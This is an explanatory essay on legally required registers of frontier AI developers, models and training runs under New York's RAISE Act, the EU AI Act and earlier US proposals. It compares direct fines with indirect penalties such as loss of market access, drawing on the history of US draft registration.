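# Mandatory registration of frontier AI developers and training runs, enforced through indirect penalties

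## Registers, licences and two kinds of penalty

Mandatory registration of frontier AI developers legally requires the companies that build the largest artificial intelligence models to enter themselves, their models or the computing work behind them on an official list. The usual penalties for ignoring such a duty are fines and prosecution. A government can instead penalise companies indirectly, by making something they want, such as access to customers, a public contract or a permit, conditional on registration. Most of the experience with indirect penalties comes from older registers, above all the US register for military conscription, where the loss of benefits took the place of prosecution. For AI, the nearest case is New York's register of large developers, which becomes binding on 1 January 2027.

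The AI models at issue are very large collections of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets those numbers from data. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. In the newer US state laws, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. Legislators use training compute because a developer can calculate it before the run begins and because it tracks what a model can do, though *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* allows for "occasional surprising leaps".

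The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the European threshold as in force and the executive order's as revoked. California and New York also use 10^26 in their laws, and both count computing used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* and the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

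These thresholds are fixed, but training runs keep growing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At that pace, someone would cross a threshold ten times the size of the largest existing run in about seventeen months. The compute figure used to determine whether the law applies also tends to come from the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a reliance on self-reported numbers in every jurisdiction it compares.

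### What a register is for

A register is an official list on which the law requires certain persons to enter themselves, a model or an activity. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes what a register gives a government as "legibility", a term from James Scott, a scholar of the modern state. Early states mapped plots of land and imposed surnames because they could not tax people they could not identify. Governments have largely relied on what companies chose to tell them about the most advanced AI models, and might not have noticed a company that said nothing.

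A register also gives officials a contact at each firm. When a business registers as a company, it names an agent who can accept legal papers, and McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Model Registries* that serving those papers is how a legal action starts, including one brought by a government. A register also shows officials which firms a later rule will bind. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the governor of New York said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". If it did, officials would already have a list of the firms concerned and would not have to compile one in a hurry.

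An authority may refuse a licence on the merits, but it accepts a registration once the form is complete. *Certified Safe* (2024) sketches a licensing scheme for AI in which a federal regulator would oversee a developer as it builds and releases any model above 10^26 FLOP, and decide whether to certify the model. Registration may use the same threshold. McKernon and colleagues want AI registers to keep accepting any complete entry for now, because safety testing and security practice are too immature for anyone to say with confidence what a licence should require.

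A one-off report, unlike a register entry, covers a particular event and is complete once sent to the authority. An example is the notice that a frontier developer in New York must send within 72 hours of a critical safety incident. A transparency document is published for the public, like the report that a New York developer must publish before or when it releases a new frontier model. Both duties are in the same statute as the register, but a developer could publish its safety report and still be missing from the register. The National Law Review advises companies to track each duty separately because each arises from its own provision.

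### Direct sanctions and indirect penalties

A direct sanction punishes the failure to register itself, for example with a fine or imprisonment. An indirect penalty is the loss of something else of value that the law makes conditional on registration. Proposals vary widely in what they would withhold from AI developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests reserving the newest generation of AI chips for developers inside a regulatory scheme. Ball (2025) would offer protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of a model only to developers that opt in to private certification. Kevin Werbach's proposal for AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf), as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes it, also makes legal protections conditional on registration. The 2025 schemes require more than registration, but withholding the same benefits would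 work equally well to enforce a registration requirement.

The best-known version penalises developers by cutting them off from customers. In *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a July 2023 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) called on countries to set up national registers of large generative models. The threshold would be slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Developers would disclose a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities confidentially, and only to the government, but would not have to hand over the model or the data files. Inadequate or deceptive disclosure would bring substantial penalties, at minimum removal from the register.

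To enforce that minimum, governments should also make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. The ban would apply to developers and to the businesses, individuals and public bodies that buy from them, and customers could ask for proof of registration. A developer that didn't register would therefore lose its lawful market without a court having to convict it. The following year, McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, kept buyers' checks on registration as the main means of enforcement and put fines on developers second.

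The Carnegie commentary appeared in the same month as *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which discussed licensing the highest-risk models and possibly making protection against theft a condition of permission to train. Hadfield and colleagues wanted the register to come first, with no other new requirements. Licensing could follow where policymakers saw a need. Hadfield has since explained that the threshold marked the point beyond which the state lacked visibility into the technology, and was never an estimate of where danger starts.

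Hadfield and colleagues also expected registration to separate scrupulous companies from the rest, since a company that evaded such a light duty would merit closer scrutiny from law enforcement. I think this argument would be incomplete if officials had only the register, because it lists only the companies that registered. Officials would have to learn of a company from another source to notice that it was missing.

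### The hard case

A ban on operating while unregistered, such as New York's, is harder to classify as a direct or indirect penalty than a fine is. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates) may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The office may also levy a civil penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file, which is plainly a direct penalty.

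As worded, the New York provision is a severe indirect penalty, because an unregistered developer loses the right to do business in the state. But it gives customers no duty to check the register, whereas under the Carnegie scheme customers turn an unregistered developer away. A company that ignored the New York register and kept operating would lose nothing until an official acted against it, and even then the provision supplies only the daily penalty, after notice and a hearing. A court order to stop operating would hurt the company far more, but someone would have to go to court to get it. When New York opened its registration portal in November 2026, a spokeswoman gave no details of how the state would act against firms that did not register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

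A useful test of an indirect penalty is whether the developer suffers the loss without a proceeding against it for failing to register. The ban works as an indirect penalty if cloud companies or large customers refuse to deal with a firm that is operating unlawfully. Otherwise, it is a direct sanction worded differently.

The ban also resembles a licensing requirement, because developers cannot lawfully do business without registering. But unlike a licensing official, an official who handles a registration checks only that the form is complete, and cannot turn the developer away because the model seems dangerous or the company careless.

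The difference between registration and licensing can become small. New York's office decides what information the form must contain, and a demanding enough form begins to work as a standard. A power to suspend entries narrows the difference further. Hadfield recommends that registration double as an "off-switch", so that officials who learn of a serious enough risk can suspend a model's entry and its buyers must stop using it. Officials can remove a false entry to protect the register, but when they suspend an entry because the model is dangerous, they are judging the model itself, after entry instead of before. McKernon and colleagues count mechanisms for taking a failing product off the market as a feature of licensing, so on their account a register with an off-switch is partly a licence.

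### Standing and event registration, coverage and currency

A person keeps up a standing registration continuously, before anyone has a particular need for the information. New York uses this kind, requiring developers to renew their statements every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the reported facts change materially. Event registration follows from a particular act, such as starting a training run or releasing a model. For example, providers within the scope of China's register of algorithms must file basic details within ten days of publication. A law can combine the two. McKernon and colleagues would have developers register each model before its release and then confirm or correct the entry twice a year.

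A standing register becomes outdated because developers register once and then move, merge or change what they do. An event register has more current entries, but it misses any event a developer doesn't report, and officials learn nothing from it about a company that is still preparing its first large run.

Coverage and currency measure these failures. Coverage is the share of those required to register who are on the register. Currency is the share of entries that are still accurate on a given day. Suppose the law requires ten developers to register, nine do, and six of the nine entries are still accurate. Coverage is 90 per cent and currency about 67 per cent. An official looking up one of the ten at random has a 60 per cent chance of finding an accurate entry, the product of the two.

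Officials can estimate how up to date a register is by checking its entries. Coverage is harder to estimate because they need to know how many developers should be registered, which the register can't show. With so few firms above the threshold, one missing developer also changes the coverage figure substantially.

A penalty may increase registration without making the register more accurate. If a customer asks for proof of registration only once, the developer has a reason to register but not to keep its entry accurate. Hadfield raises the possibility of checking a model's status every time a customer's software calls it. That would catch a lapsed or suspended registration within moments, but not an incorrect address in the entry.

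### The case for and against indirect penalties

The case for indirect penalties rests mainly on cost. McKernon and colleagues argue that a buyers' check spreads enforcement across the market and needs no large public enforcement body, and they cite the US tax service as an agency whose reach depends on how many auditors it can pay for. The loss is also automatic, because it follows from a missing entry without a prosecutor having to choose a target, prove a case and win an appeal. Hadfield adds that it reaches foreign developers, who may have no office to raid or assets to seize but do want to sell. These are good reasons, though the savings on prosecution are probably smaller for AI than for a register of millions of people. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a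 year. A government could afford to sue all of them, so indirect penalties would save it time and uncertainty in each case more than money.

One objection to indirect penalties is that their effect depends on how much the developer wants what is withheld. A ban on sales could ruin a company that relies on business customers but have little effect on one that keeps its best model for its own use. Hadfield leaves open whether the registration check should apply when a business downloads a model and runs it internally. The method also depends on gatekeepers, the bodies or firms that check registration before they grant a benefit or do business. They need a reason to check, so McKernon and colleagues propose fining those that don't, which shifts some of the punishment from developers to gatekeepers. The last objection is that the coercion is easy to overlook. A fine comes with a stated amount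 and usually a hearing, whereas a developer whose registration lapses could lose its whole market over a paperwork error without anyone having decided that the error deserved it.

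## Deciding who must register, what they report and when

The law's drafters must decide whether the register lists developers, models or training runs, whether developers file before training, at release or on fixed dates, and whether they report only their identity or technical facts as well. These choices affect how easily a developer can lose access to its market over a paperwork error, because they determine how much it has to file and how often.

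Developers are the easiest to register because there are few of them and they last for years. A company's entry also stays valid whatever it builds next, including models it never sells, but it doesn't show officials what the company is building. Registering models lets buyers check the model they are buying and lets officials suspend one model without closing the firm. However, it is difficult to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Registering training runs gives officials the earliest notice, before there is anything to sell. It would also let a cloud company ask for proof of registration before it supplies the computing. But developers would have to disclose plans that they guard closely and may well change.

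Because a release is public, officials can notice when a developer has released a model without filing, but they will not notice a model that the developer keeps for its own use. Requiring developers to file before training covers that model too, though it depends on the developer's own forecast of how large the run will be. Fixed filing dates avoid disputes about what counts as a release or the start of a run. But if the dates are two years apart, a company can plan and complete a run between them.

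A form limited to identity is quick to complete and stays accurate when a company develops new models. Technical facts, such as the amount of training compute, let officials check a company's claim that it is above or below a threshold, but they change with every model, need specialists to interpret them and are worth stealing. The EU's AI Act takes a middle course by requiring providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the authorities on request.

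### New York's disclosure statement

New York registers developers, mostly on a calendar schedule, and collects their identity and ownership details. The state legislature passed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. Hochul objected in a memorandum that the bill put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed and replaced the original article. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The register is in section 1428, and the enacted text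 matches the bill, including its drafting errors.

A company has to register if it is a large frontier developer and at least part of its work on a frontier model takes place in New York. Because a company counts as a frontier developer from the start of a large enough training run, the duty can begin before the model is finished. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a developer whose annual revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2027 would not have to register until January 2028.

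Money from investors doesn't count as revenue. Suppose a new laboratory raises $3 billion, earns $40 million and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It is a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't have to register unless its revenue, combined with that of any parent, subsidiary or sister companies, exceeds the revenue threshold. The Act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic AI research, along with Empire AI, a consortium that supplies computing to researchers.

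The disclosure statement must give the developer's name, every name it trades under, its principal address and the address of each office in the state. It must also name three contacts, so that the state can still reach someone if one of them leaves. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 per cent or more, so one with widely spread shareholdings may have nobody to list.

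Nothing in that list identifies a model, so a developer could train a far larger model than any before it and its statement would still be accurate. A developer must renew the statement when a frontier model changes owners, but officials would have no earlier entry for that model to compare with the renewed statement.

The office that keeps the register can ask for more information and can make rules, including rules for additional reporting. If it used that power to require technical facts in the disclosure statement, it would have to consider confidentiality, because the Act exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks from the state's freedom of information law but has no matching exemption for disclosure statements. Developers would have to rely on that law's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

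The duty to renew the statement after a material change is vague. The section, as the New York State Senate publishes it, does not define a material change or set a deadline for reporting one. Since a developer may not operate without a current statement, a strict reader could conclude that a private company is in breach as soon as a new investor's stake reaches 5 per cent. The office could fix this with a rule allowing, say, thirty days. Without such a rule, companies that raise money most often are the most exposed to an accidental breach.

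Registered developers also pay for the office. The department divides the office's costs among them "in pro rata shares", though the Act does not specify whether the shares follow revenue, number of models or something else. If the office cost $6 million a year and six developers paid equally, each would owe $1 million. If one failed to register, the other five would owe $1.2 million each. Registered developers therefore have a reason to report a competitor that has not registered.

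The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contacts' details. It cannot add a company that refuses to file.

The daily penalty for a missing statement also applies when a developer fails to correct false information, and the office can recover any unpaid share of its costs. A full year of default at $1,000 a day would cost $365,000, which is small compared with annual revenue of more than $500 million.

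The penalty clause is carelessly drafted. The duty applies to a large frontier developer and its "frontier model", but the penalty applies to any person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", which the Act does not define. The penalty clause also covers activity "in part" in New York, whereas the duty covers activity "in whole or in part". A court would probably read the undefined term as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, and would be very unlikely to excuse a company because all of its work was in the state. A developer could still argue both points to delay the hearing.

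### Whether the million-dollar penalties apply

Under section 1427, the attorney general may sue a large frontier developer for much larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. At $1,000 a day, a developer would have to stay off the register for about two years and nine months to owe $1 million. The wording leaves open whether section 1427 covers a missing disclosure statement, which makes a large difference to what a developer could owe.

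According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), the relevant violation occurs when a developer "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document" that the article requires. A disclosure statement is a document, section 1428 is in the same article, and filing a form through a website is transmitting it in the ordinary sense. The daily penalty is also "in addition to any other penalty" under the article, so it is hard to argue that legislators meant it to be the only one.

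On the other side, the Act uses "transmit" for the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to the office, and "file" for the disclosure statement. Section 1427 also lists failure to report an incident as a separate violation, which would be unnecessary if "transmit" already covered every document sent to the state. Legislators took the clause almost word for word from California's SB 53, which has no registration duty, so the clause's original drafters cannot have had a disclosure statement in mind.

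Official and professional summaries do not settle whether section 1427 covers a missing statement. The governor's December 2025 statement, carried in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, describes the attorney general's power as covering failure "to submit required reporting". The National Law Review treats the daily penalty and the attorney general's penalties as distinct provisions, but both could still apply. The stronger argument is probably that section 1427 covers a missing statement, because of the words about additional penalties, but it is not strong enough for an official to rely on. Legislators elsewhere could avoid the dispute by naming the registration section in the clause that sets the larger penalty.

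### The portal and its enforcers

The Department of Financial Services told EconoTimes that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 (*New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The department's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the portal. A company sets up access, confirms that the person filing may act for it, and then submits the disclosure information. The department has told developers to finish by 1 January 2027, when operating without a statement becomes unlawful.

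The state's September announcement, in WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, listed registering with DIGIT, filing a disclosure statement and paying assessments as separate items. Under the Act, a company must file the statement and pay the assessments to operate lawfully, so one that had only opened a portal account would still be operating unlawfully in January.

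DIGIT and the New York attorney general share enforcement. DIGIT keeps the register and can impose the daily penalty. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and was still hiring for it. The unit is part of her office's Economic Justice Division, and the office has encouraged employees of AI companies to come forward with complaints, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

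According to Infobae, the state can act against a company that is missing from the register on 2 January, but officials have not explained how. Section 1428 does not authorize an order for a company to stop. The attorney general can probably ask a court for one under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which covers persistent illegality in business, because the RAISE Act leaves existing remedies intact. No official has publicly promised to do so.

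### Notifying models in the European Union

The EU registers models. Article 52 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, once their capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this condition if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will, whichever comes first. Developers reserve computing for a large run well in advance, so most will know before training ends that the model will meet the condition. The Commission's 2025 guidelines therefore expect them to estimate the total training compute before the main run begins.

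The notification must include the information that shows the model meets the condition. When notifying, a provider can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

Unlike the New York office, the Commission can complete its list without the provider. If it learns of a model that the provider should have reported, it may designate the model itself, so a provider that stays silent gains only time. It may also designate a model below the compute threshold, based on criteria such as the number of users and the quality of the training data.

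The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could impose fines from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Both are direct measures that require a Commission decision. Failure to notify does not make it unlawful for customers to buy the model.

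### Reporting training runs to the US Commerce Department

In September 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed the rule that came closest to a register of training runs. It would have required American companies to report every quarter on any run above 10^26 operations that they were carrying out or planned to begin within six months. The department would then have sent them questions about security measures, who owned and held the model's parameters, and safety test results, and companies would have had thirty days to answer.

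Reports were due every three months and covered the next six, so a company that planned its runs six months ahead would have reported each one about twice before starting it. A company that planned at shorter notice might have started a run before its next report was due.

The proposal also covered any company that owned a large enough cluster of computers, even if it trained no models. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a training run would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Officials could have compared the two sets of reports and asked who was using a cluster that no developer had mentioned, a check that would be impossible if only developers reported.

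The department relied on the Defense Production Act, under which a wilful failure to answer can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. It did not add the loss of a benefit as a penalty. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025, before the department issued a final rule.

### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates the same companies as New York's Act but does not require them to register. The two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In California, large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks of using their models internally. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

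California officials can compile a list of developers from company websites and the documents they receive. They lack a simple filing that every large developer must make, whether or not it has released anything or had an accident. A company that published no framework and reported no incidents would be breaking the law, but officials wouldn't know that unless they discovered it had trained a large model.

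Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. Infobae describes it as similar to the other two laws but with independent compliance audits, and mentions no register. Auditors could partly make up for the lack of a register by checking developers' compute figures, whereas New York officials have to rely on the figures developers give them. But audits would only cover companies that have already accepted that the law applies to them.

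### How developers can stay outside the duty

In New York, a company that does all the work itself can't lower its compute total by dividing a large run into smaller ones, because the total includes fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) and other material changes. The total also includes both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer gains nothing by switching between them.

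Dividing the work between companies is a more promising way to avoid registration. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and another continues the training with the same amount. The finished model has taken 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither company is a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than the threshold. The Act's definition of a person includes a group "acting in concert", which should cover two subsidiaries or partners that planned the arrangement together. It would be much harder to apply to a company that bought a half-trained model or downloaded one that its developer had published. On a literal reading, the finished model would then be a frontier model with no frontier developer.

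The European guidelines deal with this more directly. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third as much computing as went into the original. The second company in the example used as much as the first, so it would count as a provider, and the combined total is far above the EU's threshold. The guidelines also count the computing a developer uses to generate artificial training data, which it could otherwise leave out of its figure.

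Developers can lawfully stop a training run just short of a threshold. A run of 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP produces a model almost identical to one trained with 10^26, and better training methods make models trained with that much compute more capable each year. In New York, only the legislature can change the threshold, though the office's annual reports, due from January 2028, may recommend a change. In Europe, the tactic is less reliable because the Commission can designate smaller models. A simpler remedy is a second, lower threshold, say at half the main one, above which a developer files a one-page compute estimate. Officials would then know which companies were close to the main threshold and could ask to see their calculations.

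If registration depends on release, a company can avoid it by keeping its model internal. The EU's Act mainly concerns models on the European market, and its recitals exclude some models that a provider uses purely for internal processes. New York's ban covers developing and operating a model as well as deploying it, so a company that trains one in the state must register even if it never offers the model to customers.

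Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* warns that the state's new research centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the RAISE Act does not solve this problem for unreleased models. This is largely right about public information, though large developers must also send DIGIT confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every quarter. But the Act applies only to frontier models with some connection to New York, so a company could reasonably claim that it owes no summary for a model it trains and uses entirely in another state. If the company sells a different model in New York, it will be on the register, but its entry will not reveal the unreleased one.

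### Regulating companies instead of models

Evasion of this kind is one argument for regulating companies rather than individual models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) propose basing legal duties on characteristics of the developer, such as its annual spending on AI research and development, rather than on the compute used to train a particular model. Many of the risks come from how a company behaves across all its work, such as how well it protects its models from theft or what it lets unreleased models do. Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to a model's abilities, because developers can improve results by using more compute when the model runs. A high spending threshold would exempt small companies, even one that modified a very large model.

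The argument is especially strong for a register, because a company listed for its overall spending can't get off the list by dividing a training run or holding back a release. Officials also don't have to decide whether a new version of a model needs a new entry.

The objection to a rule based on company spending is that a model can be dangerous whoever built it. As training becomes cheaper, a company with modest spending may build a model that only the largest firms could have built a few years before, and the rule will miss it. Spending is no easier to verify than compute, since a private firm's accounts arrive late and its managers have some freedom over what to call AI research. A conglomerate might also exceed the threshold through thousands of small projects without training any frontier model. And a company's registration does not tell customers whether a particular product is lawful.

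New York combines the approaches, which narrows its register. A company must register only if it exceeds both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold, so the register omits well-funded laboratories with few sales and rich companies that stay slightly below 10^26 operations. The revenue test makes sense for costly duties, such as writing and maintaining a safety framework, but less sense for a form listing addresses, owners and contacts. If the aim is to know who is building the largest models, every frontier developer should register, and the revenue test should determine only who pays the fee and who takes on the heavier duties.

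The company is still the better basis for the main entry, because it gives officials someone to contact between releases and covers internal use. The entry could include a short schedule of models and planned runs, which the company would update before each run above the threshold and again at release. Customers would check the schedule, and cloud companies could check it before supplying computing. The company would update its own details only when they changed. This design requires more filings than New York's, which gives companies more chances to miss one, so the penalty for a late update should be much smaller than the penalty for never registering.

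| Regime | What developers register or report | Trigger | Content | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act, section 1428 (binding from 1 January 2027) | The large frontier developer | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state; renewal every two years, on transfer of the model or on material change | Names, addresses, owners and three contacts; more if the office requires it | Ban on operating; $1,000 a day after notice and hearing; unpaid costs; possibly up to $1 million, then $3 million |
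| EU, AI Act, Article 52 (duty since August 2025) | The general-purpose model with systemic risk | Two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will | Evidence that the model meets the condition, with any argument for an exception | Designation by the Commission; fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | No register; safety documents and incident reports | Release, incident or regular reporting date | Safety framework, transparency report, risk summaries | Up to $1 million for each violation |
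| Illinois, SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Safety reporting similar to California's | Similar to California's, with audits | Similar to California's, with independent audits of compliance | Not compared here |
| US Commerce Department proposal (2024, never final) | Training runs and large computing clusters | Every quarter, for current activity and plans for the next six months | Activities, then answers on security, ownership of parameters and safety tests | Fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful failure |

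## US draft registration: lost benefits in place of prosecution

For about forty years the United States has enforced draft registration mainly by withholding benefits. Nearly all men living in the country, citizens and immigrants alike, must register within 30 days of turning 18 and report each change of address until January 1 of the year they turn 26. If Congress brought back conscription, which ended in 1973, the government would use the register to choose men by lottery and call them up. A small federal agency, the Selective Service System, keeps the register on a budget of about $31 million a year.

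### From prosecution to lost benefits

President Ford suspended registration in 1975, and President Carter revived it in July 1980 after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Failing to register carried only direct penalties of up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. Men registered in person at post offices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Selective Service System and Draft Registration* (2021), 87 per cent did so in the two weeks set aside and 95 per cent by the fourth month. Bernard Rostker, who ran the Selective Service System at the time, credited the face-to-face procedure. Congress had not yet tied any benefits to registration, so the threat of losing them played no part.

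The Justice Department began prosecuting in 1982, after a final grace period. By June 1983 the Selective Service System had referred 341 people, and prosecutors had obtained 11 indictments and 2 convictions. In total, prosecutors obtained 20 indictments, about five a year, and 14 convictions, and they have prosecuted no one since January 1986. The Selective Service nevertheless continued to refer suspected violators to the department, including 112,051 in fiscal 2018, far more than it could prosecute at the 1980s pace.

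Congress passed the first benefit penalties in 1982, the year prosecutions began, without waiting for prosecution to fail. The government used both methods until 1986 and after that relied on the loss of benefits alone.

### What an unregistered man loses

Federal student aid was the first benefit tied to registration. In May 1982 Senators Hayakawa and Mattingly amended the annual defence bill to deny this aid to any man who could not certify that he had registered. Representative Jerry Solomon introduced a similar clause in the House, and the provision became known as the Solomon Amendment. It took effect in July 1983, and the Supreme Court upheld it a year later.

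Congress barred unregistered men from federal job training in October 1982 and from jobs in executive agencies in 1985. The 1986 immigration law required young men to register when they applied for legal status under it. Immigration officials may also refuse citizenship to a man who knowingly failed to register, which can delay it by up to five years, according to the Selective Service System's *Annual Report to the Congress of the United States* (2025). Many states, and some cities and counties, also deny unregistered men benefits such as student aid and public jobs. Alaska denies them the cash dividend that it pays residents from its oil revenue.

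Driver's licences mainly make registration easier. In most states, when a man applies for a licence, the issuing office sends his details to the agency, which registers him. But *Military Draft Sign Ups Plunge as War Fears Rise* (2024) reports that men who have not registered may find it hard to get a licence in some states. In those states, the difficulty of getting a licence is also a penalty for not registering.

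The Selective Service System answers queries from colleges, employers and public bodies about who has registered, and universities can verify students in bulk through a web service. The agency leaves the decision about each benefit to these organizations, according to its *2021 Annual Report to Congress* (2022).

### Registration rates since 1980

The official rates cover different age groups. Rates for older groups tend to be higher because many men register late, so the 95 per cent for 2015 in the table below is not comparable with the 92 per cent for 2019.

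| Year | Men counted | Share on the register | 18-year-olds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Men due to register that summer, after four months | 95% | – |
| 1990 | Age group not stated | 93% | – |
| 1999 | Born in 1980 | 83% | – |
| 2000 | Born in 1981 | 87% | – |
| 2015 | Aged 20 to 25 | 95% | – |
| 2019 | Aged 18 to 25 | 92% | – |
| 2020 | Aged 18 to 25 | 91% | 61.8% |
| 2022 | Aged 18 to 25 | about 84% | – |
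| 2023 | Aged 18 to 25 | 84% | 39% |
| 2024 | Aged 18 to 25 | 81% | 42% |
| 2025 | Aged 18 to 25 | 78.7% | – |

Registration declined through the 1990s even though every federal penalty was in force. *Fade-Out in Draft Registration* (Mehuron, 2000) reported a fall from 93 to 83 per cent. The Selective Service System (2001) announced that the rate had recovered to 87 per cent for the next year's men, and its *Annual Report 2016* (2020) gives a rate of 95 per cent for men in their early twenties. The agency credits its high rates to electronic registration through state licence laws and other government bodies.

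The Selective Service System's *2020 Annual Report to Congress* (2021) gives the 92 per cent rate for 2019, which was two points above the agency's target. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that simplified the student-aid form and ended the student-aid penalty. By the end of 2025 the rate had fallen to 78.7 per cent, according to the agency's *Annual Report to the Congress of the United States* for that year. The agency has lowered its target from 90 per cent to the 85 per cent given in its *Congressional Budget Justification FY 2026*.

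The registration rate fell much more steeply among 18-year-olds, who have just become required to register. The agency told Congress in 2024 that 61.8 per cent of them had registered in 2020. Its annual figures are 39 per cent for 2023 and 42 per cent for 2024, when it advertised more heavily. Its 2025 report gives no separate rate for 18-year-olds.

Small changes in these rates mean little. Dividing the number of registrants by the rate gives the agency's implied estimate of how many men should be registered: about 18.5 million for 2022, 18.1 million for 2023, 18.6 million for 2024 and 18.9 million for 2025. The real number is unlikely to have dropped by 400,000 and then risen by 500,000 the next year, so some of the yearly change in the rates probably comes from the population estimates. The number of registrants fell by only about 1 per cent between 2024 and 2025. The 13-point fall in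 the rate since 2019 is probably too large to explain this way, especially as registration among 18-year-olds dropped so far. The rates also measure only coverage, since a man counts as registered even if his address is years out of date.

### Was it the penalty or the form?

The 2020 law that removed the student-aid penalty also removed a way to register, so the fall in registration that followed is not proof that the penalty had worked. The aid form had included a box that a student could tick to have the Selective Service System register him, and in fiscal 2020 about 23 per cent of electronic registrations came through the Department of Education. The agency's *Annual Report to the Congress of the United States* (2024) attributes the fall to the loss of both the penalty and the box, without separating their effects, and estimates that the form used to supply about 20 per cent of all registrations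 each year.

By a rough calculation, losing the box could account for most of the recent decline, provided that hardly anyone who would have ticked it registered in another way. Men aged 18 to 25 make up eight one-year age groups, and each year a new group replaces the oldest. If losing the box removed a fifth of each new group's registrations, a rate of 92 per cent would fall by about 2.3 points a year. The actual rate fell by about 2.7 points a year between 2023 and 2025.

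The earlier drop is harder to explain by the form. The rate fell by nearly 7 points between 2020 and 2022, but losing the box would have lowered it by fewer than 5, even if the box had disappeared immediately. It did not: in August 2021 the Congressional Research Service expected it to last until October 2023, while Military Times dates its removal to 2022. The law let the Department of Education drop the aid penalty before the July 2023 deadline, so some men may have stopped registering because they no longer needed to do so to get aid. The pandemic and revised population estimates are other possible causes, and there is no way to separate them using the national figures.

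State figures are more helpful because the federal penalties are the same everywhere. At the end of fiscal 2019, nine states had no licence law: Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Jersey, Oregon, Pennsylvania, Vermont and Wyoming. Alaska is a special case because of its dividend. In the other eight, the agency counted 2.70 million registered men aged 18 to 25 at the end of 2024 and 2.57 million a year later, a fall of 4.9 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent in the rest of the country. These eight states had 18 per cent of the nation's registrants but accounted for about four-fifths of the national decline.

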